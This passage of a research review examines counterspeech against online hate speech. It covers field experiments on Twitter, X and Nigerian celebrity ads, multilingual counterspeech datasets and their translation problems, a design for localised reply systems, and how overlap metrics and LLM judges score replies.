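Only empathy had a consistent effect. It made users 8.4 percentage points more likely to delete the tweet, or about one extra deletion for every 12 replies. They also posted 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets over the next four weeks. But they posted 92 fewer tweets overall, and the share that was xenophobic didn't change significantly, so the reply may have made them tweet less without making them less prejudiced. After a correction for testing six outcomes, no single effect of empathy was quite significant, though a joint test of four of them was.

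A year later, several of the same researchers ran a larger experiment, mainly with users in the United States. *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups reduces hate* (Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues, 2025) compared three replies meant to make people consider their target. One asked the writer to imagine reading the tweet as, for example, an Asian American. Another asked the writer to remember the last time someone attacked them on Twitter. In the third, the person replying mentioned a friend from the minority who found such tweets hurtful. A fourth reply only expressed disapproval.

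Among the 2,102 users, 5.1% of those who got no reply deleted their tweet, compared with 6.6% of those who got a disapproving reply and 8.7% of those who got one of the three appeals to perspective. The appeals therefore produced about one extra deletion for every 28 replies, while the difference for disapproval wasn't significant. The appeals didn't significantly reduce the xenophobic share of what users posted over the next four weeks. Of the 418 answers that users sent back, 13 were apologetic, while 180 repeated the xenophobia or attacked the account that had replied to them.

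Other readers may have changed their behaviour more than the writers did. Xenophobic tweets got an average of 2.0 likes without a reply and 0.9 after an appeal to perspective. Deleted tweets counted as having no likes, but few people deleted their tweets, so this probably explains only a small part of the drop. The experiment can't show whether readers became more sympathetic to minorities or just didn't want to be seen liking the tweet.

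Results also varied between the two experiments, even though the language and platform were the same. The second experiment's reply about a friend from the minority, which was the closest to the first experiment's empathy message, increased deletions by 0.12 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 for the empathy message. Chance could account for this difference, so anyone who found a similar drop between, say, Britain and India would have to rule out chance before attributing it to culture.

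The appeal to remember being attacked had slightly larger effects than the other two appeals, but not significantly. It is also easy to use in other countries, because the person who posted the hate speech supplies the example from his own life and the reply only has to name the target group. If it worked as well there, replies would need fewer local facts, but these experiments tested it only in English.

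### Replies written by a machine

In all these experiments, researchers ran the accounts under invented human identities. A program that says it is a program may have less influence, since it can't be a fellow Muslim or have an Asian American friend.

In *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023) tried openly automated replies in Poland. In August and September 2023, their software looked for Polish tweets that attacked Ukrainian refugees. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, wrote a reply to each in the role of a Polish person with humanitarian values. It used the three most relevant of 23 articles that the researchers had checked, from sources such as government institutions and the Polish press. People reviewed every draft and rejected 406 of 1,282, most often because the original tweet wasn't hateful. The account posted 753 replies,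 and 729 similar tweets got none.

The researchers measured

engagement = new likes / new views

for each hateful tweet. For tweets that started a conversation and gained at least 10 views, engagement was 23% lower after a reply (0.0266 compared with 0.0346). They made three other comparisons, using tweets with more views or tweets that were themselves replies, and none showed a significant effect. If the replies had no effect at all, four independent comparisons would still produce at least one significant result about 19% of the time, so this is fairly weak evidence. The reviewers could also reject a tweet because GPT-4 had written a bad reply to it, which presumably wasn't possible in the control group, so the groups may have differed from the start.

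Replying also made the conversations longer, raising the number of other people's answers per view from 0.0032 to 0.0081 for the same tweets. Podolak and colleagues didn't analyse whether these answers defended the refugees or insulted them further.

This is the only experiment here in which a machine wrote replies with facts from a particular country, but it doesn't show that those facts helped. About half of the replies included a link to one of the articles. Tweets whose reply had a link got about as many likes per view as tweets whose reply had none, and they got more answers. But GPT-4 determined which replies got a link, and it may have added links mainly on topics that people argue about anyway, such as money. The replies without links were also written for Poland. Podolak and colleagues say the results may not apply to other languages and cultures.

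### Fitting the post is not fitting the country

In *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024) compared replies that a language model tailored to each hateful post with fixed replies that suited any post. Replies of each type either appealed to empathy or warned of consequences. The fixed warning significantly reduced hate speech, while the tailored replies didn't reduce it and may have increased it. According to VOX-Pol's *Automatically Generating Counter-Speech*, people posted more hate after seeing the tailored replies, and the researchers suspect that users recognised that a machine had written them and resented it.

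The tailored replies in this experiment came from a language model and the fixed ones didn't, so we can't tell whether people disliked the tailoring or the use of a model. The finding is therefore not a clear reason to doubt tailoring in general. Today's models write more naturally than those of 2024 and might provoke less resentment.

The backfire is also weak evidence about localisation, because a reply can fit a post without fitting the country. Suppose a Pole complains that Ukrainian refugees live on benefits. A model could respond to his exact words but cite figures on refugees' employment in Germany. A fixed message could give the refugees' employment rate in Poland without responding to anything else he wrote. Bär and colleagues varied the fit to the post, while Podolak and colleagues combined both kinds of fit and compared their replies only with no reply.

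Fitting a reply to a user's earlier posts raises concerns about profiling and privacy, as *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* acknowledges. Using local facts doesn't require a profile of anyone. The system only needs to know roughly where the conversation is taking place, though the example of the Ecuadorian in Madrid shows that even this can be hard to determine.

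### Nigerian celebrities

The largest trial deliberately used local speakers, though it tested advertisements rather than replies. In *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026) identified 73,136 Nigerian users of X who had posted, shared or liked hate speech against the country's ethnic groups. Over 20 weeks, they tried to show about half of these users a 42-second video in which Nigerian celebrities encouraged better behaviour. X delivered the video to 46% of the intended audience.

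Hateful posts fell by 2.5% in the group assigned to see the video, which implies a fall of 5.5% among those who received it. About three quarters of the effect lasted through the following months. But people in this group posted 4.6% less overall, so, as with the empathy replies, hate may have fallen mainly because they used the platform less. The effect was clearest among users who had posted relatively little hate before.

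Jahani and colleagues did not include comparison groups that saw American celebrities, Ghanaian celebrities or ordinary Nigerians. Their trial therefore shows that a local campaign can have a small effect, but not how much of that effect came from the campaign being local.

### Why the results can't be compared by country

Leaving aside the comparison by Bär and colleagues, the field experiments differ in almost every respect:

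| Study | Users or posts | Target group | Speaker | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munger | 242 white men writing in English | Black people | "white" or "Black" man, many or few followers | 0.11 fewer slurs a day over a month, from one speaker |
| Siegel and Badaan | 957 users in Arab countries | Shia Muslims | man from the Gulf | 6.4 fewer anti-Shia tweets in the last period, from one message |
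| Hangartner and colleagues | 1,350 users writing in English | migrants and minorities | person of unknown background | deletions up 8.4 points, from empathy |
| Gennaro and colleagues | 2,102 users, mainly American | migrants and minorities | person of unknown background | deletions up 3.6 points, from appeals to perspective |
| Podolak and colleagues | 1,482 tweets in Polish | Ukrainian refugees | labelled bot | 23% fewer likes per view, in one comparison of four |
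| Jahani and colleagues | 73,136 users in Nigeria | Nigerian ethnic groups | celebrities, in advertisements | 2.5% fewer hateful posts |

Nobody tried an endorsement by a pastor in the United States or empathy in Poland, so we can't conclude that Arabs respond to religious authority, Americans to empathy and Poles to facts. The studies also measured different outcomes. A tweet can lose likes without its writer changing his behaviour, and a writer can delete one tweet and post another the next day.

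Results on the same strategy also conflict. Hangartner and colleagues found that warnings of consequences had no effect, while Bär and colleagues found that a fixed warning was the reply that worked. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions*, an analysis of over 130,000 German Twitter discussions, found that sarcasm sometimes preceded better conversations, whereas the animal pictures had no effect in English. Germans may respond better to humour, or sarcasm may work differently from animal pictures. The German study also did not assign replies at random, so people may simply have used sarcasm in discussions that were already going well. In the same data, plain opinions without insults preceded the least hate, even when they contained no facts.

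Effects on other readers are uncertain as well. In *Tackling hate speech online* (2025), 250 adults in Britain saw one of four types of counterspeech, including attempts to educate the writer of the hate speech and attempts to abuse him. Overall, the counterspeech didn't change what they intended to do next. This is compatible with the drop in likes on Twitter that Gennaro and colleagues found, because the survey measured intentions rather than likes, and its small sample could have missed a modest effect.

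The stronger results all show that a reply's effect can depend on whose authority or identity it invokes. Munger's study and Siegel and Badaan's study showed this by randomly assigning speakers or appeals within a population. They are good evidence for paying attention to local identities, but not for paying attention to local facts, which neither study varied. A familiar identity isn't always necessary, because the anonymous accounts in the empathy experiments also had some effect.

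The UCLA Initiative to Study Hate plans a global study to follow participants over time and measure how AI counterspeech affects their view of the targeted groups. The published plan includes no results. It refers to various methods of AI counterspeech but doesn't specify whether localisation will be one of them. None of the experiments described here randomly assigned people to either a localised reply or the same reply without localisation.

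### A trial that would answer the question

Such a trial could start with two countries that share a language, such as Spain and Mexico, and a group that people attack in both, such as women. Charities in each country would write a reply to each common stereotype for their own country. The two versions would use the same strategy and be the same length, but each would use local facts and the local variety of Spanish. Each hateful post would randomly receive no reply, a generic reply, the reply for its own country, or the reply for the other country. The same kind of account would post every reply.

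Crossing the replies matters because one charity may just write better than the other. Let D(Spain, Mexico) be the deletion rate in Spain after a reply written for Mexico, and so on. The benefit of localisation is

½ × [D(Spain, Spain) − D(Spain, Mexico) + D(Mexico, Mexico) − D(Mexico, Spain)].

If the Spanish charity's replies raise deletions by two points wherever they appear, those two points are added in the first term and subtracted in the last, so they cancel out. In a trial run only in Spain, the two points would have looked like an effect of localisation, even though they came from better writing.

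The foreign replies would have to be true, so a reply that gives a figure for Mexico would have to name the country. The researchers could also test whether the facts or the language matter more by varying them separately, for instance by giving some users facts about Spain in Mexican Spanish.

The trial would need to be large. Suppose a local reply gets 8.7% of writers to delete their post, and a foreign one has only half the benefit over the 5.1% who delete it anyway, giving 6.9%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of significance, the number of posts for each type of reply must be about

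n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two deletion rates. This gives about 3,500, or 14,000 posts for all four groups, nearly seven times as many as Gennaro and colleagues had. A smaller trial could easily find no difference even if localisation doubled the benefit.

A survey experiment would be cheaper and safer to run first. Random samples of Spaniards and Mexicans would read a hateful post with one of the replies, then answer questions about women some weeks later, without being reminded of the post. This would measure the effect on bystanders and show whether a reply spreads a stereotype that readers hadn't known, before anyone posts the reply in public. Women in both countries should rate the replies too, because a reply that calms the post's author could still humiliate his target.

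A study of two countries would show only whether replies that work in one also work in the other, even if it included ten thousand Mexicans. A general claim about localisation would need the same design repeated in many pairs of countries, including pairs with different languages and very different histories.

Comparing local replies with generic ones, as well as foreign ones, is important for deciding what to build. If local replies beat both, it is worth paying people in each country to collect facts. If local and generic replies do equally well and only foreign ones fail, a developer could leave out the facts and focus on avoiding mistakes.

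## How are counterspeech systems for several countries built?

Without such a trial, developers have had to decide how much local work to pay for. Translating English material is the cheapest way to cover another country, and paying people there to write their own is the most expensive. Many datasets combine the two, so the language of a reply often doesn't reveal which country its author had in mind.

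### Charities as authors

CONAN, the dataset that much of the field still uses, began with text written locally. *Basque and Spanish Counter Narrative Generation* (Bengoetxea, Chung and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 100 charity workers spent over 500 hours on it. They wrote 1,288 pairs in English, 1,719 in French and 1,071 in Italian, each an anti-Muslim message and a reply. Casual online workers would have been cheaper, but their replies tend to be simpler and more stereotyped.

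To get more data, CONAN's developers had three non-experts paraphrase the material, which took each of them about 200 hours. They also had professionals translate every French and Italian pair into English. The English part grew to 6,654 pairs, of which 2,790 (42%) came from French or Italian rather than from Britain. These could easily include a reply about headscarves in French state schools, which would puzzle a British reader.

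### Translation with human correction

To build CONAN-EUS, Bengoetxea and colleagues used Google's software to translate all 6,654 English pairs of hate speech and replies into Spanish and Basque, then had three professional translators correct the results. Many of the English replies had already been translated from French, so their Basque versions went through two translations.

The translators changed 16% of the distinct Spanish replies and 89% of the Basque ones. The errors the researchers describe are all linguistic. In Basque, for example, the software translated "free from conflict" with the word for "free of charge", and in Spanish it used masculine endings in a sentence about women. Because the translators changed only 16% of the Spanish replies, they could have adapted at most that share to Spain or any other country.

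Correcting the Spanish data improved the replies, although better Spanish doesn't make a reply more suitable for Spain. Two linguists rated 20 replies from each of several models on a scale from 1 to 5. A small model trained on the corrected data scored 3.61 for the relevance of its replies to the message, compared with 2.30 for one trained on the uncorrected data.

One model, trained only on the English pairs, was given a Basque message blaming Muslims for every suicide bombing since 2000. It replied in good Basque that British Muslims give more to charity per person than any other religious group. The reply kept a note to insert a link to statistics from MEND, a British Muslim organisation. The model is now very old, and a current one would probably leave out the note, but the training data would still be about Britain.

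*The First Workshop on Multilingual Counterspeech Generation at COLING 2025* (Bonaldi, Vallecillo-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer dataset, ML-MTCONAN-KN, which adds a few sentences of background to each pair of hateful message and reply. It contains 596 of these triplets in English, each translated into Spanish, Italian and Basque, for a total of 2,384.

Software searched English-language news and Wikipedia for background on each message, kept the 25 best articles, and picked the five most relevant sentences from them. One annotator then used these sentences to write replies, at about 17 an hour. If none of the sentences was useful, the annotator discarded the message. Messages containing stereotypes that English-language sources rarely discuss would therefore tend to be discarded before translation began.

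One of the messages demands laws to ban Judaism "from our land". The English reply is that the First Amendment protects freedom of religion as well as freedom of speech. The Italian translation keeps the reference as "il Primo Emendamento", and the Spanish one as "la Primera Enmienda". Native speakers reviewed both translations, and the wording is accurate, but the First Amendment to the United States constitution has no force in Italy or Spain. Article 19 of the Italian constitution and Article 16 of the Spanish one protect religious freedom, so a local writer could have made the same point by citing those instead.

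Translation also keeps the target groups the same in all four languages. In each, 28% of the triplets concern women, 23% migrants, 17% Jews, 17% LGBT+ people and 15% people of colour. There is no category for Roma, although prejudice against them is widespread in both Spain and Italy. The hateful messages come from an English collection that a language model helped to produce, so nobody in either country wrote them. A system built on this dataset would be multilingual, but the data would not adapt it to Spain or Italy.

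Localisation matters less for some groups than for others. Mitchell and colleagues found that gender stereotypes are the most widely shared, so many translated messages about women probably sound familiar in Spain or Italy. Translated messages about migrants are riskier, because migrants in each country come from different places and face different accusations.

### Collection within a country

Collecting hateful messages in the country itself avoids this problem. Bennie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did so for mainland China in *PANDA*, which they describe as the first Chinese counterspeech dataset. They began with 26,420 entries labelled as hateful or offensive in three existing Chinese collections, and used a language model to select 2,974. Six models then drafted replies. The software repeatedly varied the drafts by adding random Chinese words to the prompt, and favoured the versions that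 another model rated highly. Four annotators were to choose the best of the top four replies to each message and edit it if necessary.

Of the 785 messages reviewed, only 41% turned out to be hate speech, while 31% were counterspeech and the rest were neither. This left about 324 hateful messages, each with a reply chosen by a person. A system that relied on the original labels would have sent rebuttals to hundreds of people who had not posted hate speech, many of whom were opposing it.

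The messages have local content, such as one that mocks a Russian woman who teaches English in Shenyang and dates Black men. A model's reply praised her tireless efforts and her volunteer work in the community, neither of which the message mentions. The human reply said that the race of someone's partners is no reason to criticise them. Local messages therefore don't guarantee good local replies, because the models had no Chinese sources to work from and filled their replies with invented details.

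All four annotators were Han Chinese women from two provinces. They would know how Han Chinese people insult Uyghurs or Tibetans, but they couldn't say from experience how a Uyghur or Tibetan would feel about the reply.

Translation is useful even within India, because the country has many languages. Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity describe a project in Hindi and Indian English that used machine translation and had people check the grammar and cultural fit. This is safer than translating from American English, because both versions are for India and can cover the same groups, such as Dalits. In another project, on Bengali and Hindi, models trained on one language did better than models that had to transfer what they learned from one language to another.

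None of the six counterspeech datasets in their survey is in Arabic or an African language. Developers working in these languages could still start from collections made for detecting hate speech, such as the one that covers 15 African languages, whose creators favour involving local communities in defining hate speech. But developers would need to check the labels first, as the Chinese example shows, and someone would still have to write the replies.

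### What survives translation?

In a September 2026 study by Damo and colleagues, annotators labelled the same messages in English, Spanish and Italian, which makes it a good test of how translation affects stereotypes. They labelled the trait that each message assigns to its target similarly in all three languages. For instance, they found an economic accusation, such as living at others' expense, in 75 English messages, 75 Spanish ones and 76 Italian ones. Agreement across languages on the final labels for trait type was 0.72, where 1 is perfect.

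The annotators identified what a message said about a group, not whether anyone around them believed it, so the stable labels don't show that all three cultures share the stereotypes. An Italian can see that "Mexicans are lazy" calls Mexicans lazy without ever having heard the stereotype. We would expect stable labels if the translations preserved the original stereotypes.

The tone of the messages varied more. Annotators found implicit hate about four times as often in the Spanish messages as in the English ones, and agreement across languages on this label was only 0.54.

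One example suggests that translation can also change the content of an insult. The English message uses a vulgar word for the female genitals to describe any woman who wants an abortion. All four Spanish replies reject the idea that such women are promiscuous, but none of the English replies does. The translator presumably chose a Spanish insult with that meaning, so the Spanish system was responding to an accusation that was not in the English message.

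In Damo and colleagues' comparison of four prompts, the three native speakers of each language not only rated the replies but also chose the best of the four for each of the 25 messages. This gave 75 votes per language:

| Prompt | English | Spanish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message alone | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| With implied statement | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| With labels | 25 | 31 | 15 |
| With both | 42 | 33 | 58 |

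The labels clearly improved the replies in all three languages. But the experiment provides little evidence about differences between countries, because every message began in English and no prompt named a country. The paper identifies the annotators and judges only as native speakers, so the Spanish speakers could have come from Spain or Latin America.

Human judges rated "factuality" by how many specific facts a reply contained. The average rose from 2.81 to 4.39 in English and from 2.45 to 4.29 in Italian when the model received everything. These ratings don't show that the facts were true, and the model had no documents to consult.

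The system also had to infer the country. When a message complained about women who object to discrimination at work, one reply in Spanish cited a pay gap of 25% from Mexico's statistics office, INEGI, which might confuse a reader in Spain. The replies in Italian cited Italy's statistics office, Istat, a sensible choice because most Italian speakers live in Italy. Language is a fairly good clue to the country for Italian or Polish, but a poor one for Spanish, English, French or Arabic.

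Damo and colleagues also tested a model specialised in Spanish and one specialised in Italian, and both scored lower than the multilingual models. The test used small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The best current models contain far more information about individual countries, but they still need an indication of which country is relevant.

### Finding facts before writing

To stop a model from inventing facts, a developer can have it search a collection of documents first. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. Damo, Cabrio and Villata (2025) describe such a system in *Beating Harmful Stereotypes Through Facts*. It divides the documents into paragraphs and gives each one a score,

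score = similarity(hateful message, paragraph).

The system keeps the three paragraphs with the highest scores, summarises them, and writes a reply of at most two sentences. The researchers tried three similarity measures. One compares words, and the other two compare vectors that represent meaning, so they can match a message about "foreigners" with a paragraph about "migrants". Human raters and a judge model both ranked the resulting replies above those the same language models wrote without documents.

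The collection contains 32,792 English-language texts from 2000 to 2025, with 32,526 from the United Nations and only 266 from the European Union. They were chosen because official sources are less likely to contain misinformation. The collection is useful for looking up treaty provisions on discrimination, but much less useful for checking whether Muslims are "taking over" France. The Insee survey needed to check that claim isn't included because it is a national publication.

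The ranking also doesn't account for country, because the system records each document's target group, type, year and web address but not the country it concerns. A paragraph about Muslims in Myanmar could therefore score highest for a message about Muslims in France. Adding national documents to the same collection wouldn't fix this and might make it worse, since the collection would contain more figures from the wrong countries. The system should first discard every paragraph that is about another country or out of date, then rank the rest by similarity.

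A local collection can be small. Podolak and colleagues' program for Poland used just 23 articles. But someone who knows the country has to choose the articles, because official sources can spread prejudice, as Hungary's did in 2017.

### Choosing and editing a reply

Hatemeter, the 2021 platform of Chung and colleagues, let a person decide on the final reply. It suggested four stored replies from CONAN and gave volunteers an empty box for writing their own, which it then added to the store. During the trial, volunteers saved 999 edited suggestions and 335 new replies, so about three quarters of the saved replies began as suggestions.

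On average, the volunteers changed the suggestions so much that, by a rule of thumb from translation research, writing a reply from scratch would have been about as quick. Yet even those who wrote a new reply after reading the suggestions took only about four to five minutes, compared with eight for people who had seen none. The platform apparently saved time by giving people ideas rather than finished sentences. This is encouraging for localisation, because an idea can be useful in another country even when the wording and facts are not.

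Volunteers in Britain took about five minutes to edit a suggestion, slightly longer than they took to write a new reply. Volunteers in France took about two minutes to edit one. Chung and colleagues point out that the British group included professionals, who may have wanted to adapt the suggestions more. It may also have mattered that about two in five of the English replies were originally French or Italian. But Italian volunteers were nearly as slow as the British when editing replies from their own country, so the origin of the replies can't fully explain the difference.

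Relying on a local partner has risks too. The French partner was the Collectif contre l'islamophobie en France, which the government dissolved in December 2020, accusing it of Islamist propaganda. Its supporters saw this as an attack on an organisation that defended Muslims. A system that depends on one charity can suddenly lose its local reviewers, and some readers may distrust a reply because of who helped to write it.

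### A localised system, step by step

The best general-purpose models can now write fluent replies without special training. The team that won the workshop's competition in January 2025 had not trained a model on the dataset. Local data is therefore less important for teaching a model to write than for telling it what words mean in a place and which facts are true there. None of the systems above does all of this, but combining their methods may produce one that does.

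Suppose a charity in Lima wants to answer comments about Venezuelans, and someone writes under a Peruvian newspaper's post that Venezuelans have come to steal jobs.

The system first has to establish the country. The newspaper's page is a strong clue, and the volunteer can confirm it by choosing Peru from a menu. In a tool like Hatemeter, this takes a second and requires no data about the commenter. If the volunteer doesn't know the country either, they can ask the commenter in the reply, which is also a reasonable way to begin a conversation.

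The second step is to look up the comment's words and stereotype. For "veneco", a name for Venezuelans that many Peruvians use with contempt, the lexicon should give this meaning, note that some Venezuelans use the word about themselves, and include the date when someone last checked the entry. A separate record should list the accusations that people in Peru commonly make against Venezuelans. Datasets such as SeeGULL Multilingual and SHADES could supply candidates for some countries, but local people would have to confirm them. The draft reply shouldn't repeat an accusation that isn't on the list, because doing so might introduce it to new readers.

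Next, the system searches a collection of facts about Peru. In 2018 and 2022, the national statistics institute, INEI, surveyed Venezuelans living in the country, so the collection could contain figures on their jobs and earnings. Every entry needs a source, a date and a time limit after which the system stops using it.

The model then writes a draft from the comment, the discussion around it, the lexicon entries and the facts. The prompt should also describe the generalisation, as Damo and colleagues' labels do, since this helped in all three languages. A model would have to supply these labels, and nobody knows how much of the improvement would remain if it made mistakes. The reply should give the country and year for any figure. A simple program can reject any draft containing a number that doesn't appear in the facts. If the search finds nothing useful, the model can use a general argument,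 such as that every group includes all sorts of people.

Finally, someone in Peru reads the draft and posts, edits or discards it. Ideally, Venezuelans in Peru also review a sample, since the replies are about them. A person should make the final decision because software can miss offensive language. One of Damo and colleagues' Spanish replies, written in defence of women who choose abortion, asked whether men who decide against having children are also "faggots". Three judge models all rated this reply 5 out of 5 for safety, though any competent reviewer would have removed the word.

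The reviewer should also see some of the comments that the system did not answer. Otherwise the charity will not learn which local insults are missing from the lexicon.

### Posts that cross borders

The example from Lima is easy because the writer, the readers and the claim all belong to one country. Now suppose a man in London writes under an Indian news video that Dalits take university places from better students. British statistics would be useless here, because he is talking about Indian quotas. But if he had complained about a Dalit colleague in London, the reply would need British facts and law. Different parts of a reply can depend on different places:

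| Decision | Place that matters | Useful clues |
|---|---|---|
| what a word means | where the writer learned it | the writer's earlier messages in the same discussion |
| which facts and laws to cite | the country the claim is about | names, institutions and events in the message |
| which language variety and tone to use | where most readers live | the page or group where the message appears |
| whether replying is safe | where the target and the person replying live | advice from a local organisation |

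A system that stores a single "country" for each user will misread many messages from people in a diaspora. They often use one country's words to talk about another, as an Ecuadorian in Madrid might, so even a reliable location wouldn't settle what a word means.

The system also has to decide what to do when it isn't sure of the country. Let v be the value of a reply with facts from the right country, w the value of one with facts from the wrong country, g the value of a general reply, and p the probability that the system has the right country. Using local facts is better when

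p × v + (1 − p) × w > g, or p > (g − w) / (v − w).

If a correct local reply is worth 2, a general one 1, and a wrong local one −3, the system should use local facts only when it is more than 80% sure of the reader's country. These values are invented, because nobody has measured how much good or harm each kind of reply does. But the more harm a mistake does, the more certain the system needs to be. Naming the country in the reply makes a mistake less harmful, since a fact introduced with "in Peru, according to INEI" is still true if the reader is in Chile.

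A general reply may be best for a post with readers in many countries. A reply can also address only the main country, by name. A comment with figures for five countries would be long, and few people would finish it.

### What it would cost

Starting a local collection takes little time. If charity workers wrote three replies to each of the 50 most common local stereotypes, at eight minutes a reply, they would need 20 hours. Finding and checking a few dozen good sources might take a week or two. Reviewing drafts every day takes more time overall. In the Hatemeter trial, each draft took two to five minutes, so 100 drafts would take one person about three to eight hours. Drafts from better models should need less editing, but a reviewer still has to read every reply. "Tugeges" changed its meaning in Kenya within a few years, so it would be sensible to check the lexicon every few months, with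 extra checks before elections.

Keeping words and facts in separate collections avoids some duplicated work. The cost of preparing them is then roughly

(number of countries × cost of facts) + (number of language varieties × cost of a lexicon).

India could use one collection of facts for all 22 languages listed in its constitution, if the model can read a source in one language and reply in another. About 20 countries share Spanish, but each needs its own facts. Stereotypes and reviewers are harder to share, since they depend on both the place and the language.

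Machine translation saves the least work for small languages. For CONAN-EUS, translators had to correct nearly nine in ten Basque replies, compared with one in six Spanish ones. Training a model on English, Spanish and Basque together helped in English and slightly in Spanish, but not in Basque. Machine translation has since improved, but it probably still makes more mistakes in languages with little text online, which also have fewer people to correct them.

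Almost all adult Basque speakers also speak Spanish or French, and the Basque statistics office publishes in Spanish. A small charity could therefore collect its facts in Spanish, have a model write in Basque, and spend its limited time checking the language. Many small languages have no charity that replies to hate speech and no official statistics about the groups that are attacked. A developer could still offer general replies in these languages if at least one fluent speaker reads them first. Without such a speaker, it would be better not to reply in that language.

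## How can one test whether a reply fits its country?

A charity in Lima will want to check that a system's replies suit Peru before using it. A field trial like the one proposed for Spain and Mexico needs thousands of posts, so developers usually score a few hundred replies before anyone posts them. Most of the usual scores can't detect when a reply suits a different country instead, and some are higher for such replies.

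### Comparing a reply with a reference

The cheapest measures compare a machine's reply with a reference, which is a reply that a person wrote to the same message. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts how many of the reply's words and short phrases also occur in the reference, and penalises very short replies. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, even with other words in between:

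ROUGE-L = words in the longest shared series / words in the reference.

BERTScore represents each word by a vector that depends on its context, so it also gives credit for synonyms.

All three assume that the reference is right. In the ML-MTCONAN-KN dataset, the Italian reference for a message that wants to ban Judaism cites the American First Amendment. Shortened and put back into English, it reads "The First Amendment protects freedom of religion", which is seven words. Suppose two systems answer the same Italian message:

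| Reply | Words shared in order | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| "The First Amendment guarantees freedom of religion" | 6 | 6/7 = 0.86 |
| "Article 19 of the constitution guarantees freedom of religion" | 4 | 4/7 = 0.57 |

The reply that cites American law to an Italian gets the higher score. BERTScore might narrow the gap but is unlikely to reverse it, because the reply citing American law is still closer in meaning to the reference.

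Replies with worse mistakes can also score well on overlap. Moscato, Muti and Nozza (2025), in *MilaNLP@Multilingual Counterspeech Generation*, tried five versions of a system on this dataset. The version that scored best on BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore in all four languages repeated the background sentences that came with each message, whether or not they helped. In reply to a message calling Jews criminals, it wrote that after the Second World War Jews had been aggressors as well as victims. The researchers noticed this only when they read the replies, and dropped that version.

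### The 2025 shared task

In a shared task, research teams run their systems on the same data and the organisers rank the systems. Bonaldi and colleagues organised one on multilingual counterspeech in January 2025. Eleven teams took part, and the test set had 100 messages each in English, Basque, Italian and Spanish. Each team could submit up to three sets of replies per language.

JudgeLM, a language model trained on GPT-4's evaluations of other models' answers, decided the official ranking. It compared the replies to each message two at a time. The better reply earned one point, and a tie earned each half a point. JudgeLM doesn't support Basque, so the organisers trained a separate judge for that language. They also calculated the overlap measures, which produced a very different order:

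| Language | Winner by JudgeLM | Its place by BERTScore | Winner by BERTScore | Its place by JudgeLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | MilaNLP | 9th of 11 | TrenTeam | 6th of 11 |
| Basque | CODEOFCONDUCT | 9th of 10 | TrenTeam | 5th of 10 |
| Italian | MilaNLP | 7th of 9 | TrenTeam | 7th of 9 |
| Spanish | MilaNLP | 7th of 9 | TrenTeam | 5th of 9 |

In a sample of the replies, the organisers found that the winners by BERTScore repeated background sentences almost word for word, much as the references did, while the winners by JudgeLM rephrased them. One Spanish message claimed that Jews control the American government. The winning reply by BERTScore ended with communist Poland driving out its remaining Jews, which is irrelevant to that claim. The winning reply by JudgeLM said there was no evidence for the claim, but also brought up Israel, China, Poland and Turkey.

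No measure in the task tested cultural fit, so a reply in Italian about the US First Amendment could have won. Besides overlap and JudgeLM's verdicts, the organisers calculated only the length of the replies, how repetitive they were and how far they differed from the training data.

JudgeLM also ranked the human-written references below the machine replies of five teams in English and seven in Italian. Length may be part of the reason, since MilaNLP's winning replies in English, Italian and Spanish were two and a half to three times as long as the references. A longer reply isn't necessarily better in a comment thread, where many people won't read to the end.

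The team that won in Basque had also used the judge to write its replies. *CODEOFCONDUCT at Multilingual Counterspeech Generation* (Bennie, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes the technique, which resembles the one behind the Chinese dataset PANDA. The team's software generated 6,915 candidate replies to the 400 messages, repeatedly varying those the judge scored highly. Its three Basque entries took the top three places. This shows that searching for high-scoring replies works, but not that Basque speakers would like the results. The team warns that such judges may miss cultural nuances and favour replies that mean little to speakers of other languages.

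### How reliable is a model as a judge?

The organisers chose JudgeLM because of an earlier English experiment. Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2024), in *A LLM-Based Ranking Method for the Evaluation of Automatic Counter-Narrative Generation*, had three people and JudgeLM compare replies from eight systems and a set of human-written ones. They report a correlation of 0.88 between JudgeLM's ranking and the human ranking, compared with at most 0.50 for the traditional measures.

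The correlation of 0.88 is probably too high. It depends on placing the human-written replies third in JudgeLM's ranking, although their printed score is only the sixth highest. Recalculating from the printed scores gives 0.70, which is still better than BERTScore. People gave the human-written replies 17.6% of all points, while JudgeLM gave them 9.0%.

Zubiaga and colleagues suggest that JudgeLM favoured long, detailed replies, and found that it could not reliably distinguish true details from invented ones. This is a serious fault in a test of localisation, because a reply that quotes a non-existent French census would probably score well for sounding specific.

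A judge can also rank whole systems fairly well and still be poor at judging single replies. Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin compared 12 freely available models with experts who had scored 1,400 human-written English replies, in *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (November 2026). The best agreement on individual scores was 0.19, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The best agreement on which of two replies was better was 0.25 when the models compared them directly, and 0.35 when a model scored each reply separately and the researchers picked the winner from the scores, so direct comparison isn't always the better method. Some of the disagreement may come from the experts, who don't always agree with each other.

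The models agreed with one another much more than with the experts. Agreement between one pair was 0.76, but neither model's agreement with the experts exceeded 0.21 on the same task. Using several models as judges is therefore less of a safeguard than it seems. Damo and colleagues used three small models as judges, partly because two of them had also written replies in the experiment, and were reassured by how well the three agreed. But all three judges gave full marks for safety to the Spanish reply containing a homophobic slur.

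Stronger models may rate replies better. *Dynamic Knowledge Integration for Evidence-Driven Counter-Argument Generation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.82 between the ratings of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and those of human raters on 75 examples. The replies were to arguments rather than to hate speech, and today's best models are far more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

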